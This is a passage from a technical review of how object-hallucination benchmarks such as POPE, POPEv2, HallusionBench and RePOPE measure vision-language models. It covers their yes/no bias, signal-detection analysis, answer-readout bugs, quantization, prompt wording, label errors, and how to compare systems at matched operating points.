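The false-positive ratio doesn't shrink in this way, but it rests on few answers when errors are rare. It also depends on the mix of questions. Guan and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal, but their coin-toss baseline scores 0.57. Its yes percentage difference is 0.08, which implies that only about 42% of the correct answers are "yes". A random guesser therefore makes more of its errors on "no" questions because there are more of them. GPT-4V had a ratio of 0.58 and a difference of 0.058 when GPT-4 judged its answers, so it shows little sign of a lean compared with this baseline.

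The criterion corrects for the mix of questions but, as the POPE splits showed, not for their difficulty.

### What a yes-rate can hide

A model with a balanced yes-rate can still have a very high hallucination rate. Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE with object labels from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, instead of human labels. On its adversarial split, MiniGPT-4 said "yes" to 52.1% of the questions, close to the correct 50%, but its accuracy was only 61.9%. These two figures give a recall of 64.0% and a false-positive rate of 40.1%, for a d′ of about 0.6. On the human-labelled adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a less balanced yes-rate of 45.2%, but it said "yes" to only 12.1% of questions about absent objects.

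Changing the labels also moved the yes-rates of different models in opposite directions. MiniGPT-4's yes-rate fell from 66.7% with human labels to 52.1% with SEEM's, while InstructBLIP's rose from 69.0% to 83.6%. SEEM's labels are more fine-grained and contain errors of their own, and a yes-rate depends on the questions as well as the model, so neither figure is a model's "true" lean.

A yes-rate below 50% can come almost entirely from a model answering "no" about objects that are in the image. Yin and colleagues report accuracy and yes-rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, on a set where half the questions ask about objects that are present. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

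| Questions | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| MSCOCO, popular | 85.8% | 40.4% | 76.2% | 4.6% |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 83.6% | 42.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |

On the MSCOCO random split, the yes-rate is 39.2%, which is 10.8 points below the balanced rate of 50%. Misses lower it by 11.9 points and hallucinations raise it by 1.1. The yes-rate alone can't show whether the model is extremely cautious or fails to see small or partly hidden objects.

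The same model leans towards "no" on MSCOCO and towards "yes" on GQA's adversarial split. Absent objects that are harder to rule out explain only part of this difference. Within MSCOCO, moving from the random to the adversarial split raises the yes-rate by 3.4 points, all from extra hallucinations. Moving from MSCOCO to GQA adds another 11.4 points, and recall rises too. A model's initial lean matters when evaluating a method that pushes answers in one direction. Contrastive decoding did this in these experiments, raising both yes-rates.

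### Do other models lean the same way?

Yin and colleagues found similar yes-rates on MSCOCO for two other 2023 models. Across the splits, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" to 38.7–41.0% of the questions and Qwen-VL-Chat to 37.8–39.7%. Qwen-VL-Chat's yes-rate was also below 50% on GQA's adversarial questions, at 45.5%, although that run used sampling.

The lean varies more between models on HallusionBench. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the yes percentage difference was +0.33 for Open-Flamingo, +0.32 for the first mPLUG-Owl, +0.26 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, −0.02 for Gemini Pro Vision and −0.13 for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP therefore leaned towards "no" here, although it said "yes" to 69% of POPE's adversarial questions. Guan and colleagues suggest that the models with a strong yes-lean lacked balanced training instructions. But a model tuned on LRV-Instruction, which was designed to provide balanced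 instructions, still scored +0.26. Liu and colleagues had started from MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, which scored +0.19 and +0.32.

Yes-rates also vary among models released in 2025, from 38.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 67.5% for Molmo2-4B in the adversarial POPE results from *To See or To Please* quoted earlier. Each figure covers 200 questions, so its standard error is at most about 3.5 points, far too small to explain the gap. On this evidence, a newer model can lean strongly towards "yes" or "no", and its release date is a poor guide to the direction.

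### POPEv2 and masked objects

The clearest recent evidence for a yes-bias comes from POPEv2, a test of whether models rely on what an image shows, introduced in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 500 photographs at random from the MSCOCO training set, which many models see during training. In each photograph they chose an object that took up 5% to 25% of the image, preferring rare classes to keep the selection varied. They then made a copy with a black rectangle over the object, and human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible.

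Each model is asked the same question about the original image and the masked copy, such as whether there is a laptop in the image. The correct answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the copy, so the 1,000 questions are balanced. One image shows a woman and a girl looking at a laptop. With the laptop masked, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL all still answered that there was one.

The results below cover 11 models, the newest from 2024. The true-negative rate is the share of masked objects for which the model correctly says "no", so it equals 100% minus the false-positive rate.

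| Model | Recall | True-negative rate | PBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | +23.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% | +21.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-MoF-13B | 89.8% | 52.8% | +18.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | +13.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 65.8% | +14.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 64.4% | +12.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% | +10.3 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% | +10.9 |
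| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | −2.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | +15.2 |

Ten of the 11 models lean towards "yes". Larger models did not generally do better, and in the Qwen2-VL family the hallucination rate rose with size, from 5.8% for the 2B version to 22.2% for the 7B and 35.8% for the 72B. Part of that increase comes from a lower threshold for answering "yes". Under the equal-spread formulas, the 2B and 7B versions have similar sensitivity (d′ of 2.77 and 2.54), but their criteria are +0.19 and −0.50. The 72B version is also less sensitive, with a d′ of 1.97.

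LLaVA-1.5-7B has a yes-rate of 73.2% on POPEv2, against about 43% on POPE's adversarial MSCOCO questions. This is probably partly because the objects are fairly large, which makes them easier to find and raises recall, and partly because the rest of the scene still suggests the missing object. If an image showed two people looking down at a black rectangle in front of them, a person might also guess that it hides a laptop. "No" is the right answer because the instruction is to say what is in the image, but the error may partly reflect a reasonable inference about what the rectangle covers. POPEv2 shows that models often say "yes" when the context strongly suggests an object, but not that they do so in general.

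Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to training bias and argue that models hallucinate more on images they have already seen. When they applied the same procedure to MSCOCO's validation images, LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1. Because F1 depends on both the model's sensitivity and its threshold, a change in either could explain the difference.

They also looked for the source of the errors inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whether a photograph contains a dog. They used 7,000 photographs for training and validation, half of them with dogs, and then tested the probes on 177 photographs in which they had masked the dog. Even the weakest probe results were about 95% correct, compared with 80.8% for the model's own yes/no probabilities. They concluded that the activations contain the right information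 but that the last layer, the language-modelling head, fails to use it when turning activations into logits.

A difference in thresholds could produce the same gap. The dog was masked in every test photograph, so the correct answer was always "no", and a classifier that always answered "no" would score 100%. The probes were trained on balanced data, so they are unlikely to answer "no" every time. But without their recall on visible dogs, we can't tell from their accuracy on masked dogs whether they separate the two cases better than the model does.

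### Does unlearning remove the lean?

The proposed remedy, Obliviate, retrains only the language-modelling head, about 2% of the parameters. The model first writes captions for images from its own training data. The researchers compare these captions with the training captions and cut out the phrases that contain hallucinated objects, such as "there is a chair". Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

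loss = −log P(correct training text) + α × log P(hallucinated phrases)

Minimising the first term makes the correct text more likely, and minimising the second, which is weighted by α, makes the hallucinated phrases less likely. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used 12,000 hallucinated captions and 36,000 other training examples.

On POPEv2, the true-negative rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 49.0% to 84.2%, its F1 rose from 77.4 to 82.9, and its PBO fell from +23.2 to −1.1. Five other mitigation methods left this model's PBO between +16.8 and +24.1. The paper's main results don't include recall after the training, but it can be calculated from PBO and the true-negative rate. The table shows these recall values for all seven treated models, along with the d′ calculated from them.

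| Model | Recall, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 51.0% → 15.8% | 1.66 → 1.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% → 83.8% | 49.0% → 22.6% | 1.61 → 1.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% → 85.8% | 33.8% → 20.0% | 1.88 → 1.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% → 91.6% | 34.2% → 29.6% | 2.00 → 1.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% → 92.2% | 5.8% → 8.4% | 2.77 → 2.80 |
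| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% → 92.2% | 22.2% → 9.6% | 2.54 → 2.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 35.8% → 9.6% | 1.97 → 2.34 |

With Obliviate, six of the seven models hallucinated less but missed more objects. The seventh, Qwen2-VL-2B, had leaned slightly towards "no", and it hallucinated more and missed fewer. Obliviate clearly moves the threshold, usually to a more balanced position. It is less clear whether it also improves recognition, because with 500 questions of each type, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and only the gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-72B are large relative to that error.

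Unequal spreads could explain even those two. If LLaVA-1.5-7B's margins vary more for present objects than for absent ones, enough to give a plot of z(H) against z(F) a slope of 0.75, shifting the threshold alone would produce the observed change. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the slope would have to be 0.61. Both slopes are within the range Cacioli found in text-only models, although those models answered a different kind of question.

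The ablation experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B provide better evidence that the training does more than move the threshold. With only 2,000 hallucinated captions, 8,000 other examples and an α of 0.02, F1 reached 87.4 and the true-negative rate 82.2%, which implies a recall of 91.4% and a d′ of 2.29. A threshold shift alone could explain this result only if the slope were about 0.34, well below the values reported for people or text-only models. The four other ablation settings give a d′ between 2.1 and 2.2. The researchers compared the settings on POPEv2 itself, so the best result may be somewhat too high, but all five d′ values are well above the original 1.66.

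### Scoring questions in pairs

Some benchmarks penalize a lean towards "yes" or "no" by pairing questions. In MME, each image has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Chen and colleagues describe the score as the sum of ordinary accuracy and accuracy+, which is the share of images with both questions answered correctly. A model that always answers "yes" gets an accuracy+ of zero, but it still scores 50 out of 200 overall because half of its individual answers are correct. A coin toss would score 75 on average.

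HallusionBench applies the same idea across images. Guan and colleagues ask the same question about an original image and an edited version with a different correct answer, and a model gets credit only if it is right every time. They call this question-pair accuracy, although some groups contain more than two images. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 46.9% of the individual questions correctly, slightly more than the 46.0% for a coin-toss baseline, but its question-pair accuracy was only 10.6%, against 15.6% for the coin toss. InstructBLIP, which leaned towards "no" instead, scored 9.5% on question pairs.

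A low paired score doesn't prove that a model has a lean, though. Gemini Pro Vision had almost no lean, but its question-pair accuracy was 7.7% because it got most of the individual questions wrong.

If a model's errors on the two questions of a pair are independent, the chance that it gets both right is the product of recall (*H*) and the true-negative rate:

paired score = H × (1 − F)

On balanced questions, recall equals accuracy plus the lean, and the true-negative rate equals accuracy minus the lean, where the lean is the yes-rate minus 0.5. Multiplying them gives:

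**paired score = accuracy² − lean²**

Because the lean is squared, a small one has little effect on the paired score at a given accuracy. A lean of 5 points lowers the score by 0.25 points, and one of 20 points lowers it by 4. Moving the threshold away from the best position also lowers accuracy, which reduces the paired score further. With d′ fixed at 1.95, as in the earlier worked example, and equal spreads, the paired score is 69.8% at a criterion of zero, 63.5% if the criterion moves by 0.5 in either direction, and 47.8% if it moves by 1. Ordinary accuracy falls from 83.5% to 80.6% and 73.3%, respectively. Paired scoring therefore penalises a lean more heavily than accuracy does, but its result still depends on the threshold.

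Errors within a pair are unlikely to be independent, especially when both questions concern nearly the same image. If masking an object always lowers a model's margin, the model can fail a pair only by saying "yes" twice, with frequency *F*, or "no" twice, with frequency 1 − *H*. The paired score is then *H* − *F*. For the original LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPEv2, this gives 44.4%, compared with 46.7% if the errors were independent.

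In this case the model always gives the visible object a higher margin than its masked copy, yet it fails more than half of the pairs because both margins are on the same side of zero. If both were above zero in every pair, the model would score zero, like a program that ignores the image. Giving credit whenever the visible object has the higher margin would remove the effect of the threshold, but this requires access to the model's logits.

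## How far can the scoring procedure move an unchanged model's result?

Evaluation code records the model's output as "yes" or "no" using a rule called the readout, then compares that record with a human annotator's label. An error in the readout or the label can change the measured hallucination rate even if the model's answers stay the same. The wording of the prompt and the numerical precision of the model also affect the rate, but they change some of the model's answers.

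Jayakumar and Thilak came across the readout problem while trying to reproduce a baseline. They measured an F1 of 82.21 (out of 100) for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial split, but the published baselines they had planned to beat were 73.54, 79.30 and 81.00. In the evaluation code, they found a readout that could lower F1 by six points on its own.

### Two tokens the model never produces

A tokenizer converts text to and from tokens, the numbered entries in a model's vocabulary. LLaVA-1.5 uses the tokenizer of the language model LLaMA-2, which treats the space before a word as part of the word's token. "Yes" therefore has a different token when a space precedes it, and "yes" in lowercase is different again.

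| Word | Token number without a space | Token number with a space |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 3582 | 4874 |
| Yes | 8241 | 3869 |
| no | 1217 | 694 |
| No | 3782 | 1939 |

LLaVA-1.5's usual prompt ends with a label for the assistant's turn and a colon. The model's answer continues this text, so it starts with a space. Across the 9,000 POPE questions, the first token was " Yes" (ID 3869) for 3,893 and " No" (ID 1939) for the other 5,107.

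The two-token readout compares the logits of tokens 3582 and 1217, which are lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. The model never produced either token, but it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the comparison still returns an answer without an error. Jayakumar and Thilak's alternative compares the highest of the four "yes" logits with the highest of the four "no" logits. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so this eight-token readout reproduces the model's answer, apart from rare ties.

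On the adversarial split, the model answered "No" 1,644 times. In 924 of these cases, token 3582 had a higher logit than token 1217, so the two-token readout recorded a "yes". This turned 660 correct answers about absent objects into hallucinations, raising false positives from 182 to 842. It also corrected 264 answers about present objects, reducing misses from 326 to 62. All 1,356 "Yes" answers stayed "yes".

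| Split | Readout | Yes-rate | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Eight-token | 45.2% | 78.3% | 86.6% | 12.1% | 0.822 |
| Adversarial | Two-token | 76.0% | 95.9% | 63.1% | 56.1% | 0.761 |
| Popular | Eight-token | 43.4% | 79.4% | 91.4% | 7.5% | 0.850 |
| Popular | Two-token | 70.7% | 96.1% | 68.0% | 45.3% | 0.796 |
| Random | Eight-token | 41.1% | 79.4% | 96.5% | 2.9% | 0.871 |
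| Random | Two-token | 64.4% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 32.7% | 0.840 |

On the random split, the measured hallucination rate is eleven times higher with the two-token readout, but F1 is only 3.2 points lower. A reader who saw only F1 might think this was a slightly weaker model.

The two-token results look like those of a model with a very low threshold. On the adversarial split, the criterion moves from +0.19 to −0.95. The two unused logits seem to contain some information about the image, because the readout flipped 81.0% of the "No" answers about present objects but only 50.1% of those about absent ones. Under the equal-spread formulas, d′ falls from 1.95 to 1.58. However, if the slope were 0.72, both operating points would lie on the same line and sensitivity would be unchanged. The main run recorded only which of the two unused logits was higher, not their values, so its records can't be used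 to determine whether sensitivity fell.

A faulty readout can also change which methods appear to work. With the eight-token readout, the model is already slightly biased towards "no", and increasing that bias lowers F1. All nine corrections that Jayakumar and Thilak tested with this readout scored below the original model. With the two-token readout, the recorded yes-rate is 76%, so a method that only shifted the comparison between the two logits towards "no" could raise F1 from 0.761 to about 0.793 under the equal-spread formulas. That gain would come from moving the threshold, even though the original and treated models were scored with the same readout.

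### Using the same token numbers on other models

Jayakumar and Thilak ran the same test on four more models. They scored each one with LLaVA-1.5's token IDs, then again with the IDs from the model's own tokenizer. For a fourth readout, they generated up to six tokens of text and searched for the first "yes" or "no". The table shows F1 on the adversarial split.

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
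|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The eight token numbers work for mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP because their tokenizers belong to the same family as LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL have different vocabularies, in which these numbers don't stand for "yes" and "no". Their F1 of zero means the readout never recorded a correct "yes". In a separate check of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral on 500 questions, the readout recorded no "yes" at all, so the measured hallucination rate was 0%, which would look like a perfect score if reported alone.

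InstructBLIP failed under text search because the decoded text didn't begin with the answer, so the search found its first match in the wrong place. Its F1 was 0.667, the same as a program that always says "yes", but scoring the model's own tokens gives 0.818. A researcher would probably notice a score of zero and might recognise 0.667, but 0.707 or 0.761 could pass for a real result. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend looking up the token IDs for each model, checking them against the first tokens it produces, and publishing its answer to every question.

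### Published baselines for one model

Jayakumar and Thilak also collected the adversarial F1 scores that six papers report for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after applying a method. The papers are *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang and colleagues, 2025), *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Seo and colleagues, 2025), *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo and colleagues, 2024), *Global Context or Local Detail?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-Form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026).

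| Paper | Baseline F1 | F1 with the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 73.54 | 84.35 | +10.81 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 75.06 | 80.82 | +5.76 |
| Seo and colleagues | 79.30 | 80.00 | +0.70 |
| Huo and colleagues | 80.90 | 82.50 | +1.60 |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 81.00 | 81.80 | +0.80 |
| Jana, Mittal and Singh | 82.07 | 83.03 | +0.96 |

The baselines differ by up to 8.53 points, although all six papers started from the same model. Five of the six gains are smaller than the 6.13 points that the readout alone can account for. Three of the treated models score below Jana, Mittal and Singh's untreated model.

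The two largest gains were measured against the two lowest baselines. Scoring that lowered those baselines could explain this, but a low baseline also leaves more room for real improvement, and six papers are too few to tell which explanation is right. Sampling answers instead of using greedy decoding would also lower a baseline.

This doesn't refute any published gain, as Jayakumar and Thilak acknowledge. None of the six papers states its readout, and a paper that searched generated text for the answer may not have had the two-token problem. Each gain also compares two results from the same paper, so it is informative if both used the same procedure. The audit's figure of 82.21 came from a model compressed to 4 bits, so subtracting it from another paper's result wouldn't give a corrected gain.

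### Numerical precision

4-bit quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, measured how this affects LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their accuracy and yes-rate figures.

| Precision | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Yes-rate, all splits | False-positive rate, all splits |
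|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 86.1 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 41.7% | 5.7% |
| 8-bit | 86.2 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| 4-bit | 86.5 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 42.1% | 6.2% |

The 4-bit version gave a different answer from the 16-bit one on 265 questions, or 2.9%. The changes nearly cancelled out. The yes-rate rose by 0.4 points, which implies roughly 150 switches to "yes" and 115 to "no".

These results make it unlikely that 4-bit compression distorted the audit's baseline by much. They don't show that the two-token readout would lower the score by exactly 6.13 points at 16 bits, because that depends on two logits that Saha and colleagues didn't report. Their 4-bit adversarial score is 0.7 points above the audit's, so other details of the set-up matter at least as much as precision does here.

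Newer models can be a little more sensitive to reduced precision. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared three 8-billion-parameter models at different precisions. At 4 bits, Qwen3-VL's POPE accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with 149 correct answers becoming wrong and 78 wrong ones becoming correct. Idefics3 lost 1.24 points, with 257 answers changing for the worse and 145 for the better. On the object-existence questions of another benchmark, AMBER, the same two 4-bit models gained 1.28 and 1.22 points.

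One possible explanation is that compression changed how readily the models answer "yes", which could help on one set of questions and hurt on another. Rehman and Shafique report accuracy but not yes-rates, so this explanation can't be tested from their figures. A one-point change is small compared with the effect of a wrong readout but larger than three of the six published gains.

### Prompt wording

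Changing the text around a question can move the operating point much further than compression does. Jayakumar and Thilak asked LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B the first 500 adversarial questions in two formats, its own and the one designed for LLaVA-1.5. They read the answers correctly in both cases.

| Prompt format | Yes-rate | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's | 54.6% | 91.2% | 18.0% | 0.872 |
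| The model's own | 41.4% | 78.8% | 4.0% | 0.862 |

The hallucination rate fell from 18.0% to 4.0%, while F1 changed by only one point. Most of the drop comes from a shift in the criterion from −0.22 to +0.48, which makes "yes" answers less frequent. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.27 to 2.55, but with 250 questions of each type, this difference could be due to chance. The same drop in the hallucination rate would have looked like a major success if a paper had reported it for a new mitigation method.

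Evaluation toolkits also differ in prompt wording. The audit's prompt contained only the question. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) follows the official setting of LMMS-Eval, a widely used toolkit, which adds "answer the question using a single word or phrase". Two papers can therefore report POPE results for the same model using different prompts.

Where the instruction appears can matter even more. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) tested models with the instruction embedded in the image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and its yes-rate rose to 99%, while InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 54.0%. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%. The direction of LLaVA-1.5's change is clear, but its 55.0% accuracy and 99% yes-rate can't both come from a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, because a model that says "yes" to 99% of the questions in such a set can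 get at most 51% right.

Two studies of GQA, a collection of questions about everyday scenes, found similar instability outside POPE. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) asked models about colours and materials, once with the word "same" and once with "different". The models gave contradictory answers on 31.4% of the questions, saying "yes" to both versions or "no" to both. Swapping the order of two answer options changed 11.8% of the answers.

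*Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V had answered correctly and rephrased them as yes/no or multiple-choice questions. In more than 15% of cases, the models no longer gave the correct answer. This figure measures inconsistency and doesn't show whether the models leaned towards "yes" or "no".

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Even when the prompt is standard and the model's answer is read correctly, a wrong label can make the score wrong. Neuhaus and Hein built RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, by having two people relabel all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. They then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions.

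| Original label | Split | Object present | Object absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | All three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | Random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| "No" | Popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| "No" | Adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

For many of the wrong "yes" labels, the original annotators had mistaken one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. Most of the wrong "no" labels were for objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in a salad. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Errors among the "no" labels are more common in the popular and adversarial splits because their questions are about objects that are more likely to be in the picture.

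Correcting the labels can move a hallucination rate in either direction. On the random split, it raised InternVL2.5-26B's false positives from 60 to 111 and its hallucination rate from 4.0% to 6.9%. The model must therefore have wrongly answered "yes" for at least 51 of the roughly 140 objects that annotators had wrongly labeled "yes".

On the adversarial split, the same model's false positives fell from 361 to 317, and its false-positive rate fell from 24.1% to 21.2%. The 317 include the same 51 or more new hallucinations, so at least 95 of the original 361 must no longer count as false positives. In those cases, the model had said "yes" to an object that was either present or ambiguous.

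The correction changes misses even more. PaliGemma2-3B's misses on the random split fell from 305 to 102, so about two thirds of its apparent misses were due to wrong or ambiguous labels. Neuhaus and Hein didn't test LLaVA-1.5-7B, but its 326 misses on the adversarial split were counted against the same "yes" labels, and many may have the same cause. LLaVA-1.5-7B is therefore probably less reluctant to say "yes" than its POPE results suggest.

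The rankings shifted in favour of models that say "yes" less often. The table shows the ranks of six of the 17 models by average F1.

| Model | Yes-rate, original labels | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 13 | 5 |
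| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

Uneven label errors also change which threshold looks best. Let *q* be the probability that an object is really present, α the share of absent objects with a "yes" label, and β the share of present objects with a "no" label. If label errors are equally likely at every value of *q*, the probability that the label is "yes" is:

q × (1 − β) + (1 − q) × α

A "yes" improves accuracy on these labels when this probability is above 0.5. Solving for *q* gives:

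**q > (0.5 − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)**

If α and β are equal, the cut-off is 0.5, the same as with perfect labels. On the adversarial split, excluding ambiguous questions, α is about 9.3% and β about 2.8%, so the cut-off is about 0.46. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy on the original labels would therefore make the model say "yes" somewhat too readily. The effect may be larger for borderline objects, where label errors are most likely. For example, scooters that look like motorcycles are hard for both annotators and models.

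## How can two systems be compared at the same operating point?

Two systems evaluated with the same prompts, readout and labels can have different hallucination rates just because one outputs "yes" less readily. A matched comparison controls for this by adjusting the threshold of at least one system until their operating points partly match.

Moving a system's threshold requires its margins, but comparing two systems sometimes requires margins from only one. If a paper reports a single operating point for a new method, a researcher can still draw the original model's ROC curve from that model's margins. If the method's point lies on or below the curve, the original model could have done at least as well with a different threshold.

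### What each comparison holds fixed

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ROC curves | Nothing | Recall at every false-positive rate |
| AUROC | Nothing | The average of recall over all false-positive rates |
| Matched false-positive rate | Share of absent objects affirmed | Recall |
| Matched recall | Share of present objects affirmed | False positives |
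| Matched yes-rate | Share of all questions answered "yes" | Accuracy |
| d′ and *c* | Nothing, but assumes normal margins with equal spreads | Estimated sensitivity and criterion |

Suppose a method makes 100 false positives on the 1,500 absent objects of a POPE split, and the original model makes 182. To match the two counts, a researcher sorts the original model's margins for the absent objects from highest to lowest and puts the threshold between the 100th and the 101st. The original model's recall at this threshold is the baseline for the method's recall. Matching recall works the same way, using the margins for present objects.

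An exact match isn't always possible, because models often compute logits as 16-bit numbers, and their limited precision can give two objects the same margin. Jayakumar and Thilak found 8 questions out of 3,000 on which the highest "yes" and "no" scores were exactly equal. If several objects are tied at the threshold, a researcher can interpolate between the two nearest operating points.

An advantage of matching yes-rates is that the threshold can be set without labels. On balanced questions, the yes-rate and accuracy together determine recall and the hallucination rate. If two systems have the same yes-rate, accuracy alone is then a fair comparison, because each extra point of accuracy means one more point of recall and one less point of hallucination.

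*RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead matches systems on the share of answers they keep. Its method rejects doubtful yes/no answers about spatial relations, such as whether a cup is left of a plate, with thresholds set so that each system keeps about 80% of its answers. On one benchmark, the false-positive rate among the kept answers was 14.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 16.8% when answers were selected by the model's own confidence. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rates were 80.2% and 94.6%. However, keeping the same share of answers doesn't hold recall constant, and a system that mostly rejects "yes" answers will lower its false-positive rate without judging relations any better.

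### When the comparisons disagree

If one system's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere, that system has the higher AUROC and does better in every matched comparison. If the curves cross, which system does better in a matched comparison depends on the operating point the researcher chooses.

In an invented example, System A's margins vary equally for present and absent objects, and its d′ is 1.95. System B's margins vary more for present objects, so its line is z(H) = 1.6 + 0.7 × z(F), where *H* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate.

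| Comparison | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.916 | 0.905 | A |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 62.0% | 67.3% | B |
| Recall at 20% false positives | 86.6% | 84.4% | A |
| False positives at 65% recall | 5.9% | 4.1% | B |
| False positives at 90% recall | 25.2% | 32.5% | A |

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of 12.2% and a recall of 78.3%. If both systems operated there, their confusion matrices would be nearly identical. For a user who can accept a false-positive rate of at most 5%, System B is clearly better despite its lower AUROC, because AUROC includes parts of the curve where this user would never operate. Researchers should therefore choose the target false-positive rate before looking at the results, and show the whole curves as well.

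Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, prove a related result for systems that assert a claim only when its score is high enough. If one system's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, it can assert at least as many claims at any permitted error rate. The converse also holds for concave curves, so a system whose curve is lower somewhere can assert fewer claims than the other at some permitted error rate.

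Comparing d′ is the only option in the table that needs no margins, but it can show a difference between two systems with identical ROC curves. One of Jayakumar and Thilak's controls lowered the "yes" scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B by the same amount on every adversarial question. Recall fell from 78.3% to 72.5%, and the false-positive rate, calculated from precision and recall, fell from 12.1% to about 6%. This control can't change the order of the margins, so the ROC curve stays the same, but d′ rises from 1.95 to about 2.14, which looks like better recognition.

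The slope between the two operating points is about 0.5, so the margins seem to vary about twice as much for present objects as for absent ones, at least in this part of the curve. For this model and these questions, comparing d′ therefore favours whichever system says "yes" less often.

### The constant-shift control

A constant-shift control is the original model with the same number *b* added to every margin. This is the same as moving the threshold to −*b*, so it adds no information about any image. If the control does as well as a new method, the method's results are not evidence of better recognition.

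*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* uses two versions, which differ in how they choose the constant.

- The accuracy-maximising constant is the one that gives the most right answers. The paper tries values from −6 to +6. This version tests whether tuning the threshold could have produced the same accuracy.
- The method's own average shift is the mean difference between the treated and the original margins. This version keeps the average push towards "yes" or "no" and removes only the variation from question to question. If the method does no better than this control, that variation isn't helping.

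In the invented example below, a method lowers ten margins by different amounts, with an average shift of −1.0.

| Object | In the image? | Original | Method's shift | Method | Original − 1.0 | Original − 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | 3.5 | −0.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Bus | Yes | 2.8 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
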